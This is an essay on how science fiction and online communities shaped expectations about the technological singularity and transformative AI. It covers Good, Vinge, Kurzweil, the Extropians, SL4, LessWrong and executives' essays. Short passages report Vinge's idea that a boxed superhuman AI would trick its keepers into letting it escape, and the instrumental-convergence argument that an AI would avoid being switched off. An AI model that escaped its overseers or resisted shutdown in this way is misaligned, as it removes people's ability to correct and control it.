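# How fiction and online communities shape expectations about the technological singularity and transformative AI

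## What is the technological singularity, and how can a story shape what people expect?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict or control. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the term in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass readership in 2005. Universities mostly ignored it, and the philosopher David Chalmers observed in *The Singularity* (2010) that the discussion had largely taken place on internet forums, in popular books and media, and at workshops outside academia. A person's firm views about advanced AI may therefore come from a film or a forum thread as easily as from a research paper. People still disagree about whether such stories help the public see what is coming or mislead it.

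Since January 2026, several technology leaders have said that the singularity is already here. Kahn (2026) collects their statements in *Welcome to the singularity*. Elon Musk made the claim in January, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with him in July. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) the same in October. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more careful and placed humanity in the "foothills". They probably don't all mean the same thing. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman's 2025 essay on the subject described only a "larval version" of AI improving itself, and distinguished that from a system that updates its own code without human help.

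### Four terms that people run together

Chalmers distinguishes weaker and stronger senses of "singularity". In the loosest sense, people apply the word to any run of ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. The strictest sense requires speed and intelligence to go to infinity, which physics as currently understood rules out. Chalmers takes a moderate sense as the core one, in which machines design better machines, which then design still better ones. Clark's speech, published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), is closer to the loose sense, since its main claim is that AI will speed up science as a whole.

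Some of these meanings conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), contrasted Kurzweil's school with Vinge's. Kurzweil extrapolates smooth curves to predict when things will happen. Vinge argues that nobody can predict what a mind smarter than their own will do, which means forecasting stops working at some point. In their strong forms the two views contradict each other, because a chart that runs to 2099 predicts a world in which smarter minds are making the decisions.

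An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, each round faster than the last. It is one possible cause of a singularity. Superintelligence is a level of AI ability far above that of the best humans at nearly every mental task. Chalmers suggests placing it as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, whether or not a singularity follows. Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined the term for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He also gave more concrete tests, including whether AI can do, unaided and at a similar cost, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages. The definition concerns AI's effects, while superintelligence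 concerns its ability, so AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. For example, AI that made mass surveillance cheap might transform politics while remaining poor at most other things. Human engineers might also build a superintelligence slowly, over many decades, without an intelligence explosion.

"Transformative" is the most concrete of the four terms, but it is still imprecise. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable" to the industrial revolution would look like. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the same decade of change was transformative.

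### Good's argument, step by step

The case for an intelligence explosion comes from a paper by the statistician I. J. Good, which scholars date to 1965 or 1966. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It then gives the following argument.

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
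2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, so the process repeats.
5. Machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need to make.

Good attached a condition to the final step: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

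Chalmers recast this as an argument with three premises: there will be human-level AI; if so, there will soon be AI above the human level; and if so, there will soon be superintelligence. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. He allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the others.

Most of the weight rests on an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Some arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last. After 49 generations the machines are over a hundred times as intelligent as at the start, a multiple that Chalmers offers as a possible mark of superintelligence. Now suppose that returns diminish, as in his own counterexample,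 so that a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation still improves on its parent, but the total gain levels off at about 21%. Good's loop is running in both cases, and only one of them ends in an explosion. (All of this also presumes a sensible scale for intelligence. Chalmers concedes that on a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, the argument can fail.)

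A separate argument, about speed, supposes that computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling then takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. If this continued, there would be infinitely many doublings within four years. Physical limits would stop the doubling well before that point, though perhaps at a level far above the human one.

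Chalmers cautions that an explosion in one ability improves others only where they are linked, a point that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. Gains in programming skill might well lead to further gains in programming and in scientific reasoning, but it is much less clear that they would increase wisdom or happiness.

Does the real world look like the 10% case or the 21% case? *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites an estimate that research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, so each new idea takes more effort than the one before. Economists also worry about bottlenecks, since one slow step can hold back an otherwise fast process. One work reviewed in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) finds that automating AI research produces explosive growth only under demanding conditions. The speed of the loop also depends on what is being improved. *Three Types of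 Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, distinguishes between improving software, improving chip designs, and building more chip factories. Software can be improved fastest, because training a model takes less time than building a factory.

Clark accepts that ideas have been getting harder to find, but argues that AI is now reversing the trend, and he has evidence. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. Kahn describes the 722 mathematical papers on more than 370 open problems that OpenAI posted in October 2026, all produced by one unreleased model. AI can clearly do work that until recently only experts could do. But neither figure measures how much each generation of AI improves the next one's ability to design AI, which is what Good's argument depends on.

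### Picturing the future, expecting it and predicting it

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) build their interviews with Hungarian students around the distinction between imagination and expectation. Imagination is what a person can picture happening, whether or not they think it likely, while expectation is what a person or group thinks likely to happen. Someone can describe a war between humans and robots in detail and give it no chance of happening. The same person might fully expect AI to take over most office work but be unable to picture daily life afterwards. A film could enrich what people imagine without changing what they expect.

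Forecasts and scenarios differ in a similar way. A forecast is a claim about the future that events can prove right or wrong, ideally with a date and a probability. In May 2016, for example, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. A scenario is a step-by-step story of one possible future, and its author may offer it as a prediction, a warning, an exercise or a recommendation. Clark used a scenario in his IMF lecture. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Anthropic's economists had modelled an "extreme" case in which AI sharply raises productivity and scientific output, and the US economy grows from about $31 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9% a year. This is a reasonable illustration of what a singularity might do to an economy, but the dollar figure and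 the date make it easy to mistake for a forecast by Anthropic.

### Why expectations have effects of their own

Expectations about a technology can change how it develops. The standard reference on this is *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). The core idea is that a promise attracts money, skilled people and legitimacy, which make it more likely that someone will fulfil the promise. Expectations of harm also affect events, by prompting caution and calls for regulation. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) adds that promises matter most before a technology has shown its worth, when investors have little other evidence to judge it by.

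Karnofsky's forecast is a small example. It was an uncertain estimate based largely on private conversations, but it helped decide where a large funder's money went. He wrote that without it, his organisation would not have given AI risk such high priority.

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a widely shared picture of a desirable future that institutions adopt and act on. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. The US government presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and had to be contained. South Korea's government pursued "atoms for development" and made the technology part of its politics. The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

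Scholars first applied the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary to nations, and later to companies as well. But according to the Harvard STS Program's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, one person's vision does not count until other people adopt it and start working to make it real. By that test, the plans of a company with thousands of staff may well be an imaginary, unlike a lone blog post about superintelligence.

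*The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) applies both ideas to two late-2024 essays, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Neither essay announced a product or a technical result. Barkett reads both as portraying advanced AI as inevitable and the two men's companies as indispensable to a good outcome. This interpretation of the texts is persuasive, but it cannot show whether anybody believed the essays.

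### Four routes from a story to an expectation

A story can supply images. When Vicsek and Pinter asked students to imagine a bad future with AI, many thought first of *The Terminator*. People may remember an image like that for years without it affecting what they expect, so mentioning it in an interview is weak evidence of what they believe.

Stories also supply vocabulary. The Harvard STS Program's *Methodological Pointers* give the example of "Frankenfoods", a word that brings Mary Shelley's novel into arguments about food. "Singularity" has spread in a similar way. Clark credited "researchers and science fiction authors" with the idea and quoted Vinge to an audience of economists, bankers and policymakers. A shared word lets people discuss something that has not happened yet, but it can also hide their disagreements, as the announcements of 2026 suggest.

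A story can shape expectations most directly by changing how likely people think an event is, even if they do not take the plot literally. The students in Budapest mostly did not, but they thought milder versions of the problems on screen could become real. Interviews alone cannot measure this effect, because researchers need to compare the probabilities people give with and without the story.

Finally, a story can move people to act. In August 2026 Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1 and that they had been "operating on that basis". The story of the singularity may have influenced how they ran the company, but they also had growth figures to act on. Kahn reports that new sign-ups had risen 50% in a year and that company formations through one of Stripe's products had more than doubled.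 The founders might have done the same things without the idea of a singularity, and the letter does not show how much that idea influenced them.

### What better foresight would mean

*Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes foresight as the articulation of possible futures, so every science fiction writer practises it by that definition. Judging whether stories make foresight better or worse requires something measurable. Four reasonable candidates are accuracy, calibration, the range of possibilities that people consider, and preparedness.

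Accuracy is how close a prediction came to what happened. A dated claim is easy to check. For example, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and was wrong. For probabilities, a common measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the forecasts. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

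Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten AI milestones a 10% chance, and one of the ten arrives. She is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. A rival who gave that milestone 100% and the other nine 0% is also perfectly calibrated, but gets a perfect Brier score of zero because he identified which milestone would arrive. Karnofsky's forecast is hard to assess because a single estimate of "at least 10%" is compatible with whatever happens by 2036. Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many such estimates.

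Range is how many distinct futures people took seriously beforehand, and whether these included the one that arrived. Researchers can measure it by asking people to list possible outcomes in advance. Preparedness is whether workable plans, money and institutions were ready when the event came. A drill can partly test this.

A story may help on one measure and do harm on another. A frightening novel might alert a minister to a danger that no official had considered, but also leave her far too sure that it will happen. Preparing for a danger can also make a story look like a failed prediction, for example if officials read about an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, repair the weakness the story describes, and no attack follows.

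## How did the singularity move from science fiction into AI laboratories?

Vernor Vinge published his first science fiction in the mid-1960s and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982, rather than in a novel. He wrote a short article about it for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, and nearly all his later fiction dealt with it. NASA invited him to speak on the subject a decade after the *Omni* article.

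For that talk Vinge looked for precursors and found one in the mathematician John von Neumann, who had spoken of an "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann meant only ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating, whereas in Vinge's version the cause is the creation of minds greater than ours. The idea therefore went from scientists' conversation into fiction and back to scientists well before any AI company took an interest.

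### The story that nobody could write

Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee with a computer link to its brain. Vinge then tried to sell a story about a human with similar powers. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with a note: "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can describe a clever chimpanzee because the author is cleverer, but describing a mind far above the human level would require inventing thoughts that no human can have.

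By 1983 Vinge had turned this professional problem into a claim about the real future. He wrote in *Omni* that the singularity already troubled some science fiction writers because it ruled out realistic stories set more than a century ahead. Writers could set a story that late, he argued, only if a nuclear war in between kept the world simple enough to understand.

Vinge (1993) presented the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Largely because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might take the form of a single computer, or emerge from a large network, closer links between people and machines, or biology.

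Vinge argued that animals adapt by natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans left the animals, and would set off the loop that Good had described. He thought science fiction writers felt the effect first because their job was to write specific stories about what technology might do. More and more of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but their most careful extrapolations now put it in the near future.

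Vinge thought some superhuman minds were easier to imagine than others. A "weakly" superhuman mind is like a human one but runs much faster, and people can reason about it. He argued that nobody could keep such a machine locked up, comparing it to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner would surely find some "helpful advice" to give the masters that also led to escape. A "strongly" superhuman mind is different in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at very high speed would not produce human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence dealt only with the weak sort.

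The future after the singularity may be more predictable than Vinge's metaphor of a wall suggests. A poor chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but can confidently predict who will win. Vinge himself predicted a good deal about that future, including minds that copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate much faster than speech allows. He also predicted that bans would fail, since any country that gave up the advantage would see another take it. His argument is a problem for writing a detailed plot, but much less of one for judging whether powerful AI is coming or whether it would be dangerous.

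He also described what people would see if he were wrong. Hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate the complex work of making better chips, and nothing would ever "wake up". Novelists don't need to do this, and it makes the essay more like a forecast than a story. But nine of the thirty entries in his source list are works of fiction, two of them his own, listed alongside books and papers by Marvin Minsky, Roger Penrose and John Searle. He cited Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" for the idea that the great changes might take only hours. The story helps readers picture a change that fast, but it isn't evidence that one could happen.

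### Getting past the wall

Novelists found ways to write about the singularity anyway, and the SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry lists them. Some novels end before it happens. In Vinge's own *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters skip over it in a field that suspends time, and the book only implies what became of everyone else. In *Singularity Sky* (2003), Charles Stross places it long before the action begins.

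Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), a novel assembled from his earlier stories, comes closer to showing the singularity. Technological progress speeds up until machines remake the solar system as a "Matrioshka brain", nested shells of computing machinery around the sun. The reader still watches from outside, with characters who can upload their minds and come back from the dead but remain recognisably human.

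These are sensible ways to solve a storytelling problem, but they probably affect how readers imagine the singularity. A novel needs someone for the reader to care about, so these stories tend to include human survivors or witnesses. Readers who have often imagined the singularity through novels have therefore mostly imagined versions that somebody lived through.

Science fiction writers and fans also mocked the idea long before company leaders adopted it. In 1994 the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* described enthusiasm for the singularity as an illness whose sufferers dismissed genetic engineering as obsolete. A character in Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls it "the Rapture for nerds".

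### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil treated the singularity as something that could be predicted from the curve of technological progress. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the singularity to arrive in 2045. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) quotes his estimate that the nonbiological intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of 2005.

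Kurzweil bases his case on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that, over the long run, each major advance from the origin of life to the computer has come after a shorter wait than the one before. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* retells a parody by the critic HP LaLancette. In the parody, life took about 10 billion years to appear after the Big Bang, the digestive tract took another 2.75 billion, and the sphincter only 575 million more, so the universe must be on its way to becoming one giant toilet brush. The parody shows that anyone who picks the milestones afterwards can make history appear to accelerate towards almost anything.

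The parody does not weaken Kurzweil's other main evidence, the long and well-measured fall in the price of computing. Vinge had relied on a similar trend. But falling prices can only be used to estimate when the hardware will be available, and estimating when machines will be intelligent requires a further assumption.

Both men had direct contact with the technology industry. Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in 2012. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2010 talk at IAAI, a conference on applications of AI, and a 2012 talk at Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. It also lists a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" These records show that AI professionals heard the idea from its best-known advocates, but not that anyone changed their research as a result.

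### What AI researchers read

The computer scientist Hector Levesque has defined AI as the study of how to make computers behave as they do in the movies. McCarty (2022), in *AI & SF?*, thought Levesque was quite serious. Claims that fiction influences AI research are common but rarely tested. Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading for a pilot study, *What AI researchers read* (2022). They concluded from the interviews and existing evidence that literature plays a part in the focus of research, career choice, the formation of a community, communication with the public, ethical thinking, and the modelling of possible futures.

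*Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) gives examples of how fiction influenced researchers. One researcher in cognitive robotics had wanted to become a real-life Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in Isaac Asimov's stories. William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about a "cooler interface", although it did not give them their research ideas. Researchers also cited other kinds of fiction. One who worked on computers that respond to emotion said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of human behaviour, and another credited *Madame Bovary* with making them more self-aware about ethics.

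Fiction's effects on the research community may matter more than its effects on individual researchers. A major British AI centre named two of its common areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she ought to read them. Shared books help people in a field talk to each other, but Dillon warns that they may also shut out newcomers, especially if most of the favourites are by white Anglo-American men.

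Twenty interviews can show that these kinds of influence exist, but not how common they are, even in Britain, and they provide no evidence about the American companies that now build the largest models. The researchers were also describing their own pasts, and people who have spent a career in robotics may well remember the robot stories they read as children better than the other things they read. The study had no comparison group of people who loved the same stories but chose other careers. Dillon presents the six areas as a start that needs further testing.

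Stanway (2022), in *Evidencing the Interaction Between Science Fiction Enthusiasm and Career Aspirations*, ran two surveys on astronomy careers because their link with science fiction was well known from anecdotes but lacked strong statistical evidence. A next step could be to survey AI researchers in the same way, which would show how typical Dillon's twenty are. *Science Fiction in the Lives of Scientists and Engineers* places science fiction among many other influences on a career, such as family, school science, museums, the job market and luck, so a novel could matter a great deal to one person and still explain little about who enters a field.

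### Influence and legend

Some cases of science fiction influencing researchers are well documented, usually because the researchers described them. Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that after Asimov's story "Runaround" appeared in 1942 he never stopped thinking about how minds might work. He later co-wrote a techno-thriller. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues, 2022) reports that the virtual reality researcher Masahiko Inami traced his use of reflective materials for an invisibility effect to the camouflage in *Ghost in the Shell*. This is much stronger evidence of influence than the company iRobot taking its name from Asimov's *I, Robot*, because a company can choose a name after deciding what to build.

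Two robot ethics charters, one from Chiba University in Japan and one from South Korea, refer to Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, according to Osawa and colleagues. This is slightly odd, since most of the stories in *I, Robot* depend on robots behaving in ways that the laws alone do not predict. Vinge objected to the laws because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

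Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, although people often say he invented it in a story. His fiction did inspire Minsky to spend six months working on a space elevator with scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, but they failed. Dillon concludes that such direct influence is very rare and that many claims of it are apocryphal.

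The magazine Nautilus matches technology billionaires with formative novels: Bill Gates with *Stranger in a Strange Land*, Sergey Brin with *Snow Crash*, and Jeff Bezos with Banks's Culture series. Some of the men named the books themselves, but this is weak evidence that the novels shaped their business decisions, because almost any decision is compatible with a favourite novel.

In the examples that Dillon reports, researchers talked about wanting to enter a field, about interfaces, and about societies worth imagining. None of the examples concerns a date or a probability. The interviews are fairly good evidence that fiction affects what AI researchers imagine and care about, but they don't show whether fiction also makes them expect a singularity sooner, or at all.

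### Fiction in the chief executives' essays

Dario Amodei of Anthropic took the title of *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan. In passages that Barkett analyses, Amodei explains that he had previously said little about the benefits of AI, partly to avoid "sci-fi baggage" such as uploaded minds and space exploration. He thought such language carries hidden assumptions about which futures are desirable. He then predicts cures for most cancers and a doubling of the human lifespan, and grants that this is radical by most standards "other than sci-fi singularity visions". The comparison with science fiction makes a lifespan of 150 years look moderate.

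Amodei also uses fiction to support his argument. In Banks's *The Player of Games*, a man from the Culture, a society with broadly liberal values, defeats the emperor of a society organised around a ruthlessly competitive game. Amodei concludes that liberal values can win even on their opponents' terms. He may be right, but the novel is not evidence for it because Banks chose the outcome.

Sam Altman of OpenAI went further and put Vinge's word in a title, *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). Vinge had described an abrupt change, a throwing away of all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". By July 2026, when Altman agreed with Elon Musk that the singularity had arrived, the word could refer to something executives live through and comment on while running their companies. It had largely lost the sense of something unknowable, which was Vinge's main point.

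(Altman's title also resembles "The Gentle Seduction", a story by Marc Stiegler that discussed the singularity in *Analog* in 1989. He may have had it in mind, or he may never have read it. Legends about influence often start from a likeness of this kind.)

### Do these essays turn a story into authority?

Barkett identifies four techniques that Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* shares with Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024). One is to disavow prophecy while making prophecies. Amodei criticises leaders who talk about AI like prophets of salvation, then writes some ten thousand words about the end of most disease and the lasting triumph of liberal democracy. Another is to present AI as the next stage of history. Altman traces a path from the Stone Age to the "Intelligence Age" and sums up decades of disputed research and investment in the words "deep learning worked", which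 leaves out the people who chose to fund it.

The other two techniques play down risks and commercial interests. Both authors admit risks, but in Barkett's view the admissions never change the forecast. Altman, for example, answers the worry about jobs by observing that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. Neither author discusses competitors, revenue or investors, although the futures they describe are hard to picture without companies like theirs. Because two rivals with very different styles produced the same structure, Barkett infers that it comes partly from their companies' position, not just their personalities.

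This inference about causes is weaker than the reading of the essays because it rests on only two documents, and Barkett accepts that imitation and shared market pressure may explain part of the similarity. The method is also difficult for an author to pass, since it treats both Amodei's long caveats and Altman's single sentence of caution as ways of gaining credibility. Amodei spends part of his essay on five things that could slow progress, including the speed of experiments and the need for data. Barkett grants that this is a real attempt to set limits but still treats it as a device that makes the optimism look calculated, so it is unclear what an honest optimist could have written instead.

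Belsunces Gonçalves makes a harsher argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. He calls it a "sociotechnical fiction", something imaginary that people in science and technology present as fact. Ordinary hype ends in disappointment when a product fails to arrive, but what he calls the "deep hype" around AGI promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point, so nobody can check the promise and investors keep funding it. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion, to pursue a goal that researchers could not agree how to define. According to reports, OpenAI and Microsoft's own test for AGI was $100 billion in profits. Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers identity checks for a world full of AI, so he had a stake in the solution to the problem he described.

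One reply is that the leaders believe what they say. Barkett does not dispute this, and says the mismatch in Amodei's essay is not evidence of bad faith. There is also some evidence of sincerity from before the boom. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. He already had a start-up to promote, but OpenAI did not yet exist and nobody was raising tens of billions of dollars on the idea. Still, people can gain money and influence from a prediction they honestly believe.

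The stronger reply is that AI has advanced very fast. Belsunces Gonçalves wrote in 2025 that AGI was not technically feasible and remained "almost entirely speculative". The mathematical papers that OpenAI posted a year later are hard to reconcile with the idea that investors were paying for a fiction. Some of the promises he cites can also be checked because they came with dates, including Legg's date of 2028, Demis Hassabis's claim that AGI would begin to arrive in 2030, and Amodei's suggestion that it could come as early as 2026. His point about definitions is more convincing, since a company that never says exactly what would count as AGI, or as a singularity, can announce it or postpone it as it likes.

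Fast progress also supports only some of the essays' claims. It supports the prediction that very capable AI was close, but it is much weaker evidence for Amodei's guess that AI could speed up biological discovery tenfold, or perhaps even a thousandfold, a range that Barkett points out did not come from any model. It is not yet evidence that liberal democracy will win a lasting victory. Barkett's main complaint would stand even if every technical prediction came true, because it is about accountability. Altman and Amodei answer mainly to their investors, whereas a democratic government that promotes nuclear power has to answer to its voters.

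## What did online communities do with the idea?

A small group of enthusiasts argued about the singularity by email long before company leaders wrote essays about it. The argument later moved to blogs and public forums. Many participants stopped looking forward to the singularity and started trying to make it safe. Some of them founded charities, and some of their readers now work at AI companies.

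### The Extropians

The Extropians were libertarian technology enthusiasts of the 1990s who hoped to live forever and copy their minds into computers. Their best-known figure was Max More, whose Extropy Institute ran an email discussion list. In 1991 an Extropian named Mark Potts defined a "singularitarian" as a person who believes in the concept of a singularity. The press found the Extropians amusing. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), an *Observer* cover story, described a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to privatise the oceans and the air.

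*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil, the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who joined as a teenager, among the list's members. Traffic varied widely. Wilson (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, relayed figures showing that 21 people posted 24 messages during a quiet spell around the end of May 1994. One folder of the *Extropians* archive, apparently covering a single month in 2000, holds 1,633 messages. The group's magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to *The Extropian Creed*.

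More recalled, in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter, that the novelist Charles Stross had credited years of reading the mailing list for the ideas in *Accelerando*. If he remembered correctly, some of the ideas that readers admired as Stross's own invention came from the list.

In September 1998 Hanson tried to get the list to examine Vinge's claims one at a time. The programmer Hal Finney challenged the popular analogy that people could no more understand a superhuman mind than an insect can understand people. He replied that a butterfly does predict the one thing about humans that matters to it, that large animals are dangerous, so people might manage some simple predictions about their successors. Hanson questioned whether faster processors lead to faster progress, since human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed,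 and a century of ever-faster computers had barely changed the rate of economic growth.

Vinge joined in and ranked the possible outcomes. He thought a very abrupt takeoff was the most likely. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage complicated software. Hanson then gave up and complained that Vinge's concept was too loose to analyse and that everyone else wanted to discuss their own version. The exchange was still better than most of what novels or magazines offered at the time. Hanson's objection about growth is close to the one economists raise now, and Vinge had to say in public how he might be wrong.

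### From discussion to a charity

Some members wanted to spend less time discussing the singularity and more time bringing it about. In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring it about "as fast as possible". The list's charter banned philosophy, ethics, and any debate about whether a given future was desirable in principle. Yudkowsky approved each member himself. He hoped to bring enthusiasts with no money together with AI researchers, science fiction authors and "Internet tycoons", and he openly planned to relax the entry standards for any interested millionaire. The word "Singularitarian", which in 1991 had meant a believer in the singularity, now meant an activist trying to bring it about.

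On January 1, 2000, Yudkowsky posted a document called "The Plan to Singularity" to three mailing lists, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The first message on a new list, SL4, followed in February. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of his scale for how startling an idea about future technology is. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, explains that the list was based on the idea that most people can't reason clearly about technology several levels beyond what they are used to, so those who can should have their own place to talk. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the founding of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to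 July 2000.

Yudkowsky founded the institute to speed up the arrival of superintelligence. Within eight months he began to worry that a very intelligent machine would not automatically be kind, and he turned to the problem of making AI friendly. Whether artificial general intelligence would be safe or dangerous by default became an important question on SL4, where people argued over whether the singularity would kill them. SL4 had followed, within about two years, a list whose charter ruled out asking whether the singularity was desirable.

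### LessWrong, effective altruism and r/singularity

Hanson and Yudkowsky later wrote together on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning, where they also argued about the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky expected that one AI system might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, while Hanson expected progress to be spread across many competitors. The institute published both sides of the debate as a book.

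LessWrong grew out of that blog in 2009. It is the main forum of the "rationalists", people who try to reason better by studying cognitive biases and probability. Many of its first users came from the Extropian and SL4 lists. For *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, Na and DeDeo (2022) collected 25,841 posts from the site and 708,807 replies, about 27 per post. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes LessWrong as one of many hubs in a wider culture that discusses exponentially improving AI, and as the setting for thought experiments such as Roko's basilisk.

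People on the Effective Altruism Forum debate which causes deserve money and careers. A group of philosophers and charity workers in Oxford coined the term "effective altruism" in 2011, and *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022) gives the definition that the movement's leaders endorsed: using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, then acting on the answer. Anyone on the forum who thinks advanced AI might be catastrophic has to compare that risk with problems such as malaria, and say how much a donation would reduce it.

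The Reddit forum r/singularity is far larger than any of these and much easier to join. The Hive Index's *About r/singularity* lists about 4.0 million members, about 240,000 of whom joined within a year, while Notifier's *Subreddits Similar To* lists 3,809,357. Its stated subject is everything related to the singularity, including AI and human enhancement. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) studied it alongside forums for Christians, Buddhists and people with AI companions, as a place where users raise speculative questions about both existence and technology.

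Research on the mood in these communities is thin and partly out of date. *Excitements and Concerns in the Post-ChatGPT Era* (2023) found that r/singularity was one of the communities whose comments leaned towards the more positive AI topics. The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI—the tech community or the general public?* found that, across nearly 34,000 Reddit comments, technology communities were more sharply divided about AI than the general public. *The Singularity Is Becoming a Deployment Problem*, from the newsletter The Lurk Report, counted one month's posts in 2026. It found that robotics was the most discussed topic, with 26 posts and more than 8,700 comments, and that users were asking less about how fast AI was improving and more about what happens when it enters factories, classrooms and wars.

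Those counts also show how few members comment. The robotics posts drew about 335 comments each, so even if a different person wrote every comment, fewer than one member in ten thousand took part in a typical thread. Most of the four million members are readers, who may pick up expectations as they would from a magazine, without having to defend a view.

### What taking part does to an idea

People who join these communities have to learn their vocabulary. "Instrumental convergence", for example, is the claim that intelligent agents will tend to pursue the same few subgoals whatever their final goal is. An AI built to cure a disease and an AI built to win at chess would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither can succeed once it is off. Naming the argument lets people build on it without repeating it. But the name also makes a conjecture sound like an established effect,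 so a newcomer who picks up the term from friends may accept the argument without checking it.

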